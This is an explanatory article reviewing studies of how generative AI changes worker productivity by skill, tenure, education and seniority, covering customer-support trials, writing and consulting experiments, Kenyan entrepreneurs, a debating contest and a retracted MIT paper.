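# Who gains when workers use AI: the evidence by skill, seniority and age

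## What does it mean for a worker to capture a productivity gain?

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, employers have given clerks, lawyers, programmers and consultants generative AI tools, which produce text, computer code and other material on request. Economists have tried to measure the effect, and most look for a productivity gain, meaning a rise in what a worker produces in an hour. Workers capture some or all of that gain when it makes them better off, through higher pay, easier work or shorter hours. Output can also rise without workers getting any of these benefits.

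The experiments also differ in whose output rises most. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten recent studies. In seven, including trials in customer support, legal work and professional writing, AI narrowed the gap in output between stronger and weaker workers, an effect known as compression. In the other three, on investment analysis, entrepreneurship and debating, the stronger performers pulled further ahead. These gaps are in output between people doing the same job, not in pay, so a beginner who partly catches up with a veteran colleague may still earn the same wage as before.

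### Who has a claim on the gain

The value an AI tool adds can be split among the worker, the employer, the customer who buys the work and the company that supplies the AI. Suppose an employee costs $10,000 a month and produces work worth about that much. A tool that raises output by 15% adds about $1,500 of value a month. If the supplier charges $300 a month, the other three have $1,200 to divide, but if it charges $1,500, the supplier captures the whole gain.

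Some employers do face charges on that scale. Landymore (2026) reported in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that Uber had capped each employee's AI use at $1,500 a month, soon after a senior executive complained that the productivity gains did not clearly justify the cost. According to the payments company Ramp, the firms that used AI most spent around $7,500 per employee a month, or $90,000 a year, many times the price of an ordinary chatbot subscription.

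AI suppliers' revenue is large, though much of it does not stay with them. OpenAI reported revenue of about $2 billion a month in March 2026, and Anthropic reported an annual rate above $47 billion in May, according to *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson 2026). But Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. Peterson also calculated that the two companies would need combined revenue of $733 billion to $2.79 trillion a year within ten years to justify their valuations at their spring 2026 funding rounds. That range, which depends on the financial assumptions, is roughly ten to forty times the spring figures. Some of the revenue could come from drug royalties or ownership stakes instead of fees. It could also never come, since firms that control factories or distribution networks may keep the profit from a technology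 that somebody else invented.

Customers gain when the price falls or the service improves. The accounting firm KPMG pressed its auditor, Grant Thornton UK, for a lower price, arguing that AI made the work cheaper and threatening to go elsewhere. The fee fell by 14%, from $416,000 to $357,000, according to The Irish Times' *KPMG pressed its auditor to pass on AI cost savings* (2026). KPMG had also argued that its books were simple and that Grant Thornton already knew them well, so the cut cannot all be credited to AI. Few customers seem to have done as well. Average audit fees had risen over the previous year in all but one of the European countries surveyed. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, lawyers at Norton Rose Fulbright said that clients pay less when AI saves time. But large American law firms had raised their rates by more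 than 10% in a year, which is enough to cancel a 9% cut in hours.

Customers also gain when service improves at the same price, though that gain is harder to value. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which customers finished their chats slightly faster and rated them slightly higher when staff had an AI assistant. They were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days.

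The employer usually decides how to use whatever remains of the gain. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), the employer can share it through wages or shorter hours, expand output and employment, or cut staff and keep the surplus. Competition in the firm's market and its workers' bargaining power affect the choice. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports that AI help raised output by 15% in a software company's customer-support operation, and calculates that the firm could handle the same caseload with 12% fewer hours of work. The paper has no data on pay. Managers thought that bonuses, which made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, may have risen with output, but said that firms commonly raise the targets when too many people hit them.

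Workers can also take a productivity gain as slack during the working day. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Among those who had used generative AI in the previous week, it cut working time by an average of 3.8%. There was almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved and the change in their output, and Suh and Oh concluded that workers were taking most of the saving as slack. But workers estimated both quantities themselves, and errors in such estimates push any correlation towards zero. The evidence that workers saved time is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they used it.

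Danish workers gave a different account. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024 and found that 85% of chatbot users put the time they saved into other job tasks. The two surveys don't quite conflict, because someone who moves a spare half-hour from drafting to meetings will report no extra drafting. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites 2025 research in which workers more exposed to AI worked longer hours instead of gaining leisure. As for pass-through, the share of a gain that reaches workers as pay, the Danish study's tax-based records ruled out an average effect on earnings of more than 2%.

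### Skill, tenure, seniority, age and education

The word "beginner" can refer to several things that researchers measure separately. Skill is how well a person can do the work. Experimenters can't observe it directly, so they usually substitute baseline performance, which is how well the worker did before getting the tool. Tenure is time in the job, and seniority is rank in the firm. Researchers also measure age and formal education. These traits overlap, but a 50-year-old who has just changed careers has little tenure, and some new workers outperform their colleagues within weeks.

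Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated skill from tenure. They ranked support agents on speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, then estimated the tool's effect by skill while holding tenure constant, and by tenure while holding skill constant. Tenure varied less in the Alibaba trial, where every agent had been in the job for under a year and most for four or five months. Its "top performers" are therefore the best of a group of newcomers, and the trial has little bearing on veterans. Both studies followed people doing much the same job, so neither compares workers at different job levels.

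Workplace experiments are also a poor guide to how AI's effects on productivity vary with education. Employers sort people by schooling when they hire, so colleagues in the same job tend to have similar qualifications. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues avoided this problem in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?* by running a randomised online experiment, outside any firm, with people of very different schooling.

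Age and experience can predict different outcomes even within one survey. With other characteristics held constant, Koreans in their twenties were about 32 percentage points more likely than those in their fifties to have adopted generative AI, while experience made no clear difference. Among users, Suh and Oh found that age did not matter for time saved, but each extra ten years of experience went with a saving about one percentage point smaller. A study that recorded only age or only experience would have missed one of these patterns.

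Skill at using AI may also affect who gains. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports an education experiment in which the ability to set an objective, judge the tool's answers and refine them predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. If that holds in workplaces, sorting workers by their output before AI will miss some of what determines their output with it.

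### How experimenters isolate the effect of a tool

People who take up AI differ from people who do not, and may be keener or more desperate. Random assignment removes this problem by letting chance decide who gets the tool, so any later difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce comes from the tool. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, separates laboratory experiments, which recruit participants for set tasks under close control, from field experiments in real workplaces, which are messier but closer to ordinary work.

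In a four-week field experiment that began on 23 January 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 5,940 customer-service agents to work with an AI assistant (2,895 agents) or without it (3,045). The assistant, which ran on Alibaba's own Qwen models, suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Agents could send, edit or ignore the suggestion.

Companies often introduce a tool in waves instead of assigning it at random. In such a staggered rollout, researchers compare workers who already have the tool with workers who are still waiting for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied one that took place mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, with a tool that ran on GPT-3, an OpenAI model now many generations old. Only two trainers ran the introductory sessions, so agents on the same team got access at different times. The weakness of this design is that managers choose who goes first. Agents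 who eventually got the tool had been resolving 2.0 cases an hour before they got it, compared with 1.7 for agents who never did.

A method called difference-in-differences deals with such head starts by comparing changes instead of levels. It takes how much agents improved after getting the tool and subtracts how much other agents improved over the same months. When the researchers adjusted only for month and location, the tool appeared to raise output by 24%. When they compared each agent with his or her own past and allowed for the improvement that comes with time in the job, the figure fell to 15%. The estimate will still be wrong if managers give the tool to people who were about to improve anyway, a problem that random assignment avoids.

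Even with random assignment, a worker who has a tool may leave it alone. At Alibaba, 17.9% of the agents with the assistant never used it, and 6.2% used it in every chat. The trial therefore yields two answers. The effect of access (economists say "intention to treat") is the average difference between everyone offered the tool and everyone not offered it. The effect of use (the "local average treatment effect") is the difference it made to those who used it because it was on offer. The second comes from the first by a division:

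effect of use = effect of access ÷ extra use that access brought about

Access to the AI tool raised the average customer rating by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Using the tool raised it by 0.184 points, about four times as much, which implies that access increased use by about 23 percentage points. Dividing the effect of access by that increase gives the effect of use only if access does not affect people who don't use the tool. Ni and colleagues checked this by looking at the agents who never used it, and found no significant change in their results.

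Comparing users directly with non-users would have been a worse measure than either figure, because agents with lower ratings and shorter tenure used the assistant more. This difference in use also complicates any finding about who gains. If access has a larger effect on beginners, the tool may help them more each time they use it, or they may use it more often. Cruces and colleagues chose access as their main measure and compared its effect between people with more and less education.

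### Problems with sorting workers by past output

A worker's output in any month depends partly on ability and partly on luck. Suppose every agent in a call centre is equally good and resolves 2.5 cases an hour on average, but in March luck raises half of them to 3 and lowers the other half to 2. A researcher using the March figures would label the first group "strong" and the second "weak". In April the luck evens out and both groups return to 2.5. The weak group appears to have gained 25% and the strong group to have lost 17%, even though no new tool was introduced. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and in the data it looks the same as compression.

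The best protection against regression to the mean is a randomised control group sorted in the same way, because its lucky and unlucky members will drift back too. Averaging over several months also helps. Brynjolfsson and colleagues averaged their rankings over three months, then plotted raw output before and after the rollout for strong, middling and weak agents. Output rose in all three groups, whereas regression to the mean would have lowered the strong group's output.

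The share of problems solved also has a ceiling. An agent who already solves 95 problems in every 100 can add five at most, while one who solves 70 can add 30. If the tool helps both, the measure will reflect the gain mainly in the weaker agent. In the customer-support study, the average was already high before the tool arrived, at 82% of chats. Cases per hour has no such limit, which is a good reason to prefer it.

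At Alibaba, the ratings of the top fifth of agents fell, and their customers came back with the same problem more often. A ceiling on ratings could hide an improvement but could not cause a decline. Regression to the mean would have lowered the ratings of the best agents in the control group too, so it is more likely that the assistant hindered the top agents who had it.

### Percentage gains and absolute gaps

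Suppose a novice resolves 2 cases an hour and an expert resolves 3. An AI tool might raise their output in either of the following ways.

| | Novice | Expert | Gap in cases per hour | Expert's output as a multiple of the novice's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 2.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Novice gains 30%, expert 5% | 2.60 | 3.15 | 0.55 | 1.21 |
| Novice gains 20%, expert 15% | 2.40 | 3.45 | 1.05 | 1.44 |

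If the novice gains 30% and the expert 5%, the gap between them narrows both as a ratio and in the number of cases resolved. If the novice gains 20% and the expert 15%, the ratio narrows but the expert's lead in cases resolved grows. Because the expert starts out resolving 50% more cases, the novice's percentage gain has to be at least one and a half times the expert's to keep that lead from growing. Researchers who say that AI "helped beginners most" may mean that beginners had the larger percentage gain or the larger gain in output. Benzell and Myers use the plain difference in output in their model, and note that other common measures of inequality, such as the Gini coefficient, scale the difference by an average or total.

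Which measure matters to the two workers depends on how they are paid. At a piece rate of $5 a case, productivity gains of 20% and 15% raise the novice's earnings from $10 to $12 an hour and the expert's from $15 to $17.25, widening the gap by 25 cents. If both have a fixed hourly wage, neither earns more until the employer raises the rate.

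## In which jobs do beginners and weaker performers gain most?

### Customer support

The best evidence that weaker workers gain most comes from customer support, where firms already count every case. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, the gap between strong and weak agents narrowed both as a ratio and in cases resolved. The company's 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered technical questions by text chat from small American businesses. Agents in the weakest fifth resolved about 0.5 more cases an hour once they had the GPT-3 assistant, a rise of 36%. The rate among the strongest fifth did not change significantly, and the average gain was 15%. (A 2023 draft by Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave 14% on average and 34% for novice and low-skilled agents, and people still quote those figures.)

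The results by tenure were similar. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 cases an hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing. Skill and tenure each predicted the gain even when the researchers held the other constant. They estimated a 30% gain for less skilled and less experienced agents together.

New agents started at about 1.8 cases an hour with or without the assistant. Those who had it from their first day reached 2.5 after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten months. On most measures, agents with two months' tenure and the assistant did at least as well as agents with more than six months' tenure and no assistant. Another group got the assistant in their fifth month. Until then they had improved at the same pace as agents without it, and afterwards they improved faster, which makes it less likely that managers had simply given the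 assistant to fast learners. However, these comparisons include only agents who were still in the job at each point. Fewer newcomers quit when they had the assistant, so the groups may have come to differ in other ways.

Most of the gain came from speed. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter than the usual 43 minutes, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points, too small an increase to distinguish from chance.

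The tool's training may explain why weaker agents gained most. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled by outcome and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Weak agents therefore saw suggestions modelled on strong agents' habits, while strong agents saw suggestions close to what they would have written anyway. The chat transcripts fit this explanation, since low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones. Agents who followed the suggestions most closely gained about 25%, and those who followed them least gained 10%. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so some of that difference may reflect other differences between the agents.

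The assistant also helped most with moderately rare problems, shortening chats about them by 14%. The reduction was 10% for payroll and account questions, which made up half of all chats and which agents already knew how to answer. Chats about the rarest problems became 11% shorter, and the assistant offered no suggestion when it had too few past chats to learn from.

The most skilled agents handled a few more chats an hour but solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were a little less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate answer when they could have written a better one. They still increased their use of the suggestions as fast as other agents. That could harm later versions of the tool, because the developer trains it on the top agents' chats.

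Three years later, Alibaba's trial tested a newer model on simpler work. Its agents handled refunds, exchanges and delivery problems in chats that lasted about eight minutes. Ni and colleagues ranked the agents by their customer ratings in the four weeks before the trial and divided them into fifths. The table gives the figures for agents who had the assistant, and the last column shows the estimated effect of access.

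| Agents, by earlier ratings | Share of chats in which they used the tool | Average rating before | Average rating during the trial | Estimated effect of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.15 | +0.19 |
| Third | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | −0.02 (not significant) |
| Highest fifth | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.28 |

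The gap in ratings between the lowest and highest fifths fell from 1.8 points to 0.9. Every group worked out what the customer wanted 4% to 11% faster, but only the lowest and middle fifths finished the whole chat significantly sooner. About 38% of chats led to a repeat contact. Access to the tool did not lower that share on average, and in the top fifth it raised the share by 0.9 percentage points. Ni and colleagues think the average did not fall because company rules fix what an agent may offer a customer, and the assistant did not change those rules.

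### Why did the best agents at Alibaba do worse?

Ni and colleagues attribute the decline to a disruption in how top agents worked. Alibaba's agents handle two or three chats at once, so a customer may wait while the agent answers somebody else. Using the tool led the top fifth of agents to spend about 27% longer in other chats before coming back to the first, whereas most other groups came back sooner. Top agents also took 9% longer to reply overall. The delays came late in the chat, after the stage when the assistant offers suggestions, and more of these agents' customers got back in touch within ten minutes. Repeat contacts after that did not rise significantly. This timing fits the explanation, because a customer who returns within minutes may well have given up on a slow conversation.

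The researchers also tested four other explanations and found no support for them. The assistant's diagnosis matched the agent's final record about as often for top agents as for the weakest, so top agents did not receive worse diagnoses. They used the tool less than half as often as the weakest agents, so they were not relying on it too heavily. They also took less time to decide whether to accept a suggestion (6.4 seconds, against 7.7 for the weakest fifth), and they had no more chats open at once than top agents without the tool.

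The evidence for disruption is still weaker than it looks. The 27% increase is significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard. A larger problem is regression to the mean, which the control group removes only if the analysis compares top agents who have the tool with top agents who don't. Ni and colleagues' regressions apply the same daily adjustment to all agents rather than a separate one to each fifth. If the weakest agents in the control group improved and the strongest declined as luck evened out, these regressions would attribute the same drift among agents with the tool to the tool itself.

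There is reason to think this happened. Customers rate only about one chat in seven, so the researchers ranked each agent on an average of roughly 37 ratings, few enough for luck to matter. The estimated effects in the table are also close to the plain before-and-after changes. Using the tool raised ratings in the weakest fifth by an estimated 2.1 points, which would take these agents from 2.2 to 4.3, above the best agents in the company. That is hard to believe when the tool raised ratings by 0.18 points for users overall.

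The same drift could also explain the signs of disruption. Before the trial, agents who spent longer away from a chat got lower ratings for it. Some agents probably reached the top fifth because they'd had an unusually undistracted month, and they would have become more distracted afterwards even without the assistant. The average effects don't depend on the ranking and are sound. It is also clear that weaker agents used the tool more. A small loss of quality among top agents is still plausible, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found one, but its size at Alibaba is uncertain.

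### Writing and consulting

Writing tasks let researchers test people from several occupations at once. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online between 27 January and 21 February 2023 (some later papers give the number as 444). They included marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each completed two assignments of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release, a short report or a delicate email. Between the assignments, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had to go through a similar sign-up. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

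The control group took 27 minutes on the second assignment. The group with ChatGPT took 11 minutes (40%) less, and its grades were 18% higher, or 0.45 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average, which lets researchers compare effects on tests with different scales.

With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one or two points while people with high first grades stayed where they were, which narrowed the gap in quality. Weaker and stronger writers both saved about ten minutes, so the gap in speed changed little. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 in the control group and 0.14 in the ChatGPT group. A correlation of 0 means the first grade is no guide to the second, and 1 means it is a perfect guide. Regression to the mean cannot account for the difference between the groups, because luck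 affects both groups' grades equally.

The gap in grades narrowed because most people submitted text written largely by ChatGPT. Of the people offered ChatGPT, 33% handed in its first answer unchanged. Another 53% said they had edited it, but on average they worked for only 3.3 minutes after pasting it in. When Noy and Zhang had evaluators grade ChatGPT's raw output, it scored as well as the work people submitted with its help. Editing produced no improvement that the graders could detect, so good writers had little chance to do better than poor ones.

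Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, studied harder work and stronger workers. Their 758 participants were consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which hires about 1% of applicants. All of them first did a task without AI, to measure baseline performance. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course in writing prompts. GPT-4 was the most capable model available in June 2023, and the experiment used the version from late April 2023.

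About half of the consultants, 385 people, worked on a plan for a new shoe, from the first idea to a press release. The plan had 18 parts, and human graders scored each one out of 10. Consultants without AI averaged 4.4, those with GPT-4 averaged 5.7, and those who had also taken the course averaged 5.9. Consultants with AI also completed 12% more parts and worked 25% faster.

Consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 43% with AI, and those in the upper half by 17%, according to Cruces and colleagues' summary. Both percentages compare AI users' scores on the second task with their own scores on the first, not with the scores of consultants who had no AI. Regression to the mean would therefore exaggerate the weaker half's improvement. The weaker half probably did gain more, because Noy and Zhang's experiment, which had a comparison group without AI, also found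 larger gains for weaker performers. But the difference between the two halves is likely to be smaller than the reported gap.

The other 373 consultants got a task that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the course. AI users finished sooner, and graders found their recommendations more coherent, so a client would have had trouble spotting the wrong ones.

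GPT-4 is now many generations old, so the task is poor evidence of what current models get wrong. But it shows that skilled people can be slow to notice when a tool is failing, even on familiar work. This hardly mattered in the shoe exercise, because GPT-4's answers were good and consultants who accepted them did well.

### Law and central banking

There is less evidence from other professional work, but it is mostly consistent with this pattern. Marsal and Perkowski (2025) randomly gave staff at the National Bank of Slovakia access to generative AI for tasks similar to their usual work. Quality and speed improved for most staff, and the tool was especially useful for non-routine work. Cruces and colleagues list the experiment among those in which people with low baseline performance or little experience gained more.

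Choi and Schwarcz (2024) tested AI on law school exams. According to Dell'Acqua and colleagues' summary of the results, students at the bottom of the class improved enormously, while students at the top did worse with AI than without it. This resembles the decline among the best support agents. However, exams favour AI more than legal practice does, because an exam question gives the student all the facts and nobody has to find out what the client wants.

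The pattern also appeared before chatbots. Kanazawa and colleagues studied software that directed taxi drivers to streets where they were likely to find customers. It cut drivers' search time by 5%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the least experienced drivers benefited most. Like the support assistant, the software gave newcomers knowledge that experienced workers had already picked up on the job.

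### People with less schooling

Between September and November 2025, Cruces and colleagues recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45 to compare people with different schooling. The 520 people in the less educated group had finished secondary school but had either not started a further degree or completed less than half of one. The other 654 had completed more than half.

Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a problem at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop, along with a report containing text, a chart and a table. Participants had to work out what had gone wrong and reply with a solution. About half, chosen at random, had an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded. Another model, GPT-5-mini, scored the replies out of 10, with two-thirds of the marks for content and the rest for writing. Two economics students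 marked a tenth of the replies by hand, and their scores agreed closely with the model's.

Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, that places its average member above about 71% of the less educated group. Access to the assistant raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834:

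gap with AI = 0.548 + 0.834 − 1.242 ≈ 0.14

The assistant therefore closed about three-quarters of the gap, and the remaining 0.139 could be due to chance. Less educated people with AI did about 0.7 standard deviations better than more educated people without it. For a task like this one, an employer with the tool could hire a secondary-school leaver and get better work than a graduate would produce without it.

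The remaining gap may be larger than measured. With AI, about 21% of the more educated people scored between 9.75 and the maximum of 10, compared with 13% of the less educated. Some of those near the maximum might have pulled further ahead on a harder test. The gap in speed didn't narrow. The assistant saved the more educated group about a minute and a half and the less educated group about one minute, a difference that could be due to chance.

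Records of the conversations help explain why a gap remained. Both groups used the assistant about equally, sending about three messages and asking for help with about 61% of the task. But the more educated gave it more detailed instructions, and their first message was more often specific. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste in the assistant's reply whole, while the more educated more often combined it with their own writing, which gave them a chance to correct it. The more educated also had a larger advantage when everyone answered follow-up questions without the assistant.

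AI can narrow a gap between education groups only where one exists. Cruces and colleagues piloted their task to make sure that schooling would affect performance. Haslberger and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with a representative sample of working-age people in the United Kingdom and found that performance without AI did not differ by education, so AI had no such gap to close.

### What do these tasks have in common?

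In each of these experiments, the worker had to produce something well defined, such as a closed chat, a press release or a reply to a manager, which made it easy to give the problem to the tool. The AI support assistants read the customer's messages as they arrived, and Noy and Zhang's participants could describe their assignment in a short prompt. Noy and Zhang caution that much real work has vaguer aims, and that deciding what to do is part of the job.

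The knowledge needed for a good answer was also available in written form. Support centres store their chats, so a developer can see which replies solved the problem, and Alibaba's agents follow standard procedures for each type of complaint. The writing tasks called for clear, fairly general prose, which GPT-3.5 could already produce, and required no inside knowledge or precise facts. But two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work said it was no use to them, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

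Somebody could also judge the result quickly. A support customer answers within minutes, so an agent who sends a poor suggestion soon finds out. In the writing and business tasks, graders could assess a reply by reading it, without waiting months to see whether the advice worked. The consultants who chose the wrong brand got no such quick feedback. Programming has some of these features, since a computer can test whether code runs, but trials with programmers have produced conflicting results about who gains.

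Researchers chose many of these tasks because they suited an experiment. Noy and Zhang needed short assignments that strangers could do online, and Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the shoe exercise beforehand to make sure GPT-4 did it well. Their results are good evidence about such tasks, but not about how much of people's work they make up. A support agent resolves cases all day, so a 15% gain in cases is close to a 15% gain in the whole job. A marketing manager may write only one press release a month, so saving 11 minutes on it would make little difference to the whole job.

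## In which jobs do stronger or more experienced people gain most?

A handful of studies have found that people who were already doing well gained most from AI in work where they have to choose among its suggestions. A shopkeeper who asks an AI tool how to raise profits, for example, gets several suggestions and has to decide which to try, whereas a support agent who gets a good suggestion can send it and close the chat. These studies are smaller than the customer-support ones, and they include one that many people relied on but MIT has disowned.

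### Business advice in Kenya

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest experiment, which followed 640 small-business entrepreneurs in Kenya for five months. Randomly chosen entrepreneurs could put business questions to a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp. The rest received a standard business guide, according to ICTworks (2024), so the experiment compares the assistant with another source of advice rather than with no advice.

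On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a version of the paper later accepted by *Management Science*, estimates the effects separately for weak and strong businesses. The assistant made entrepreneurs who had been doing poorly before the experiment do nearly 10% worse, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. If those figures are right, two shops that would have taken in $200 and $600 a month would take in about $180 and $690 with the assistant, so the stronger shop would take in almost four times as much as the weaker one instead of three.

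Weak and strong entrepreneurs seemed to ask similar questions and get similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A chatbot's only information about the business is what the owner types, so it can't account for a shop next door that already sells the same thing for less. The owner has to judge which suggestions suit the business, and owners who are good at that probably had stronger businesses to begin with. Struggling businesses may also have too little cash to carry out good advice properly, and a half-finished change can cost more than it brings in.

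The experiment compared four groups: weak and strong entrepreneurs, each with and without the assistant. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 160 people, which is not many given how much small firms' profits vary from month to month. The assistant's effect on weak businesses was more than 0.20 standard deviations below its effect on strong ones. If the researchers had measured each firm only once, chance alone could easily have produced a difference of 0.16. Adjusting for each firm's earlier results reduces this chance variation, so the finding may well be real, but its size is uncertain. Otis and colleagues state the loss among weak businesses more firmly than the gain among strong ones.

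### A debating competition

Debating is also hard to hand over to a chatbot, since a speaker has to answer whatever the opponent says. For *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) ran a debating competition for 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. The students debated one-on-one about economic policy questions, such as whether the state should set rents. Each spoke for three minutes and later had two minutes to reply and conclude.

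Nobody used AI in the first round. Half the students, chosen at random, then got 20 minutes of training and could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to prepare for the remaining debates. The other half could use only the ordinary internet. Three experienced judges, who did not know about the experiment, scored a recording of each debate out of 50.

The average score was 0.7 points, or about 2%, higher with ChatGPT, a difference that could be due to chance. Roldán-Monés then split the students by whether they held a scholarship for academic excellence and, separately, by their first-round scores. The table shows average scores for the later rounds, adjusted for first-round scores and differences in background.

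| Students | Number | Score without ChatGPT | Score with ChatGPT | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarship | 21 | 30.2 | 33.8 | +11.8% |
| No scholarship | 121 | 30.5 | 31.0 | +1.5% (not significant) |
| Upper half in the first round | 68 | 30.3 | 32.0 | +5.7% |
| Lower half in the first round | 72 | 30.7 | 30.1 | −2.1% (not significant) |

The largest gain is estimated from only 21 students with scholarships, about nine of whom had ChatGPT. With the full set of adjustments, ChatGPT helped scholarship holders by 3.1 points more than it helped the others, with a margin of error from about zero to more than six points. The comparison between the upper and lower halves includes nearly everyone but is also imprecise. ChatGPT helped the upper half by 2.4 points more, with a margin from about zero to nearly five. Roldán-Monés calculated that the competition could reliably detect an average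 effect only if it was at least 0.4 standard deviations. Differences between two groups' effects are even harder to detect.

The two measures of ability also identify different students. Scholarship holders averaged 29.4 points in the first round, the same as everyone else, and were about as common in the lower half as in the upper. Nearly all of them (95%) felt comfortable in the language of the debate, compared with 52% of the others, so fluency may have helped them use ChatGPT's material. The first-round score is also a doubtful guide, since it comes from one short debate, and only 35% of the upper half had been in a debating competition before, compared with 60% of the lower half. Both measures gave results in the same direction, which is some reassurance, but 142 people are too few to establish the claim.

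Roldán-Monés attributes the result to the type of task. Weak performers do at least as well as the AI when they can copy its answer, but strong performers get more out of its material when they have to use it in a live exchange. The judges' marks partly support this. Scholarship holders who had ChatGPT gained 1.4 to 1.9 points out of 10 for the credibility of their evidence, their rhetoric, their rebuttals and the superiority of their arguments. The other students gained only in clarity, by 0.2 points. Roldán-Monés suggests that ChatGPT helped these students organise a speech but that they couldn't tell its good evidence from its bad, which mattered because the model was prone to inventing references.

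However, the rules allowed students to read their speeches from paper or a screen, so a weaker student could have read out ChatGPT's text for the three-minute opening. Only the reply to the opponent was hard to prepare. If strong students gained more only because weaker students couldn't copy ChatGPT's text, their advantage should have appeared mainly in rebuttal, but they gained almost as much for rhetoric and evidence.

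Benzell and Myers list another experiment in which stronger performers gained more, a study of investment analysis by Kim and colleagues. In investing, as in running a shop, a person can follow sound advice and still lose money, so it is hard to learn whose advice to trust.

### Scientists and economists

People cited one paper as proof that top scientists gain most from AI, but six months after it appeared, MIT said its data could not be trusted. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* in November 2024. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the paper credited the tool with 44% more new materials, 39% more patents and 17% more product innovations.

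The paper's findings do not count as evidence. On 16 May 2025, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked the website hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom the paper had acknowledged in a footnote, said that nobody should rely on its findings. MIT did not publish the details of its review. By then, *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress had all cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*. Summaries of AI's effects written before May 2025 may therefore rely on it.

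Newer evidence about researchers comes from economics. *Equalizing or Polarizing? Generative AI and Research Productivity in Economics*, by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang, combines publication records from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research network, with a text-based measure of AI-assisted writing and a survey of 227 academic economists. It is Jiang's job-market paper at the University of Michigan, the work a new PhD shows to possible employers.

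According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (2026), greater exposure to AI went with a larger gap in output between senior and junior economists, and a smaller gap between those with research assistants and those without. Junior economists used AI more heavily and were more likely to use agentic tools, which carry out several steps of a task without further instruction. Jiang and Wang therefore conclude that seniors pulled ahead by getting more out of AI rather than by using it more. In their model, AI makes studies easier to carry out, which helps economists without assistants, and raises the value of accumulated expertise, which helps senior economists.

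These results are observational, so something other than AI may have widened the seniority gap among economists at the same time. Leading economics journals can take years to publish a paper, so some of the articles that appeared after ChatGPT's release must have been written before it came out. The evidence that AI changed the average number of working papers was weak.

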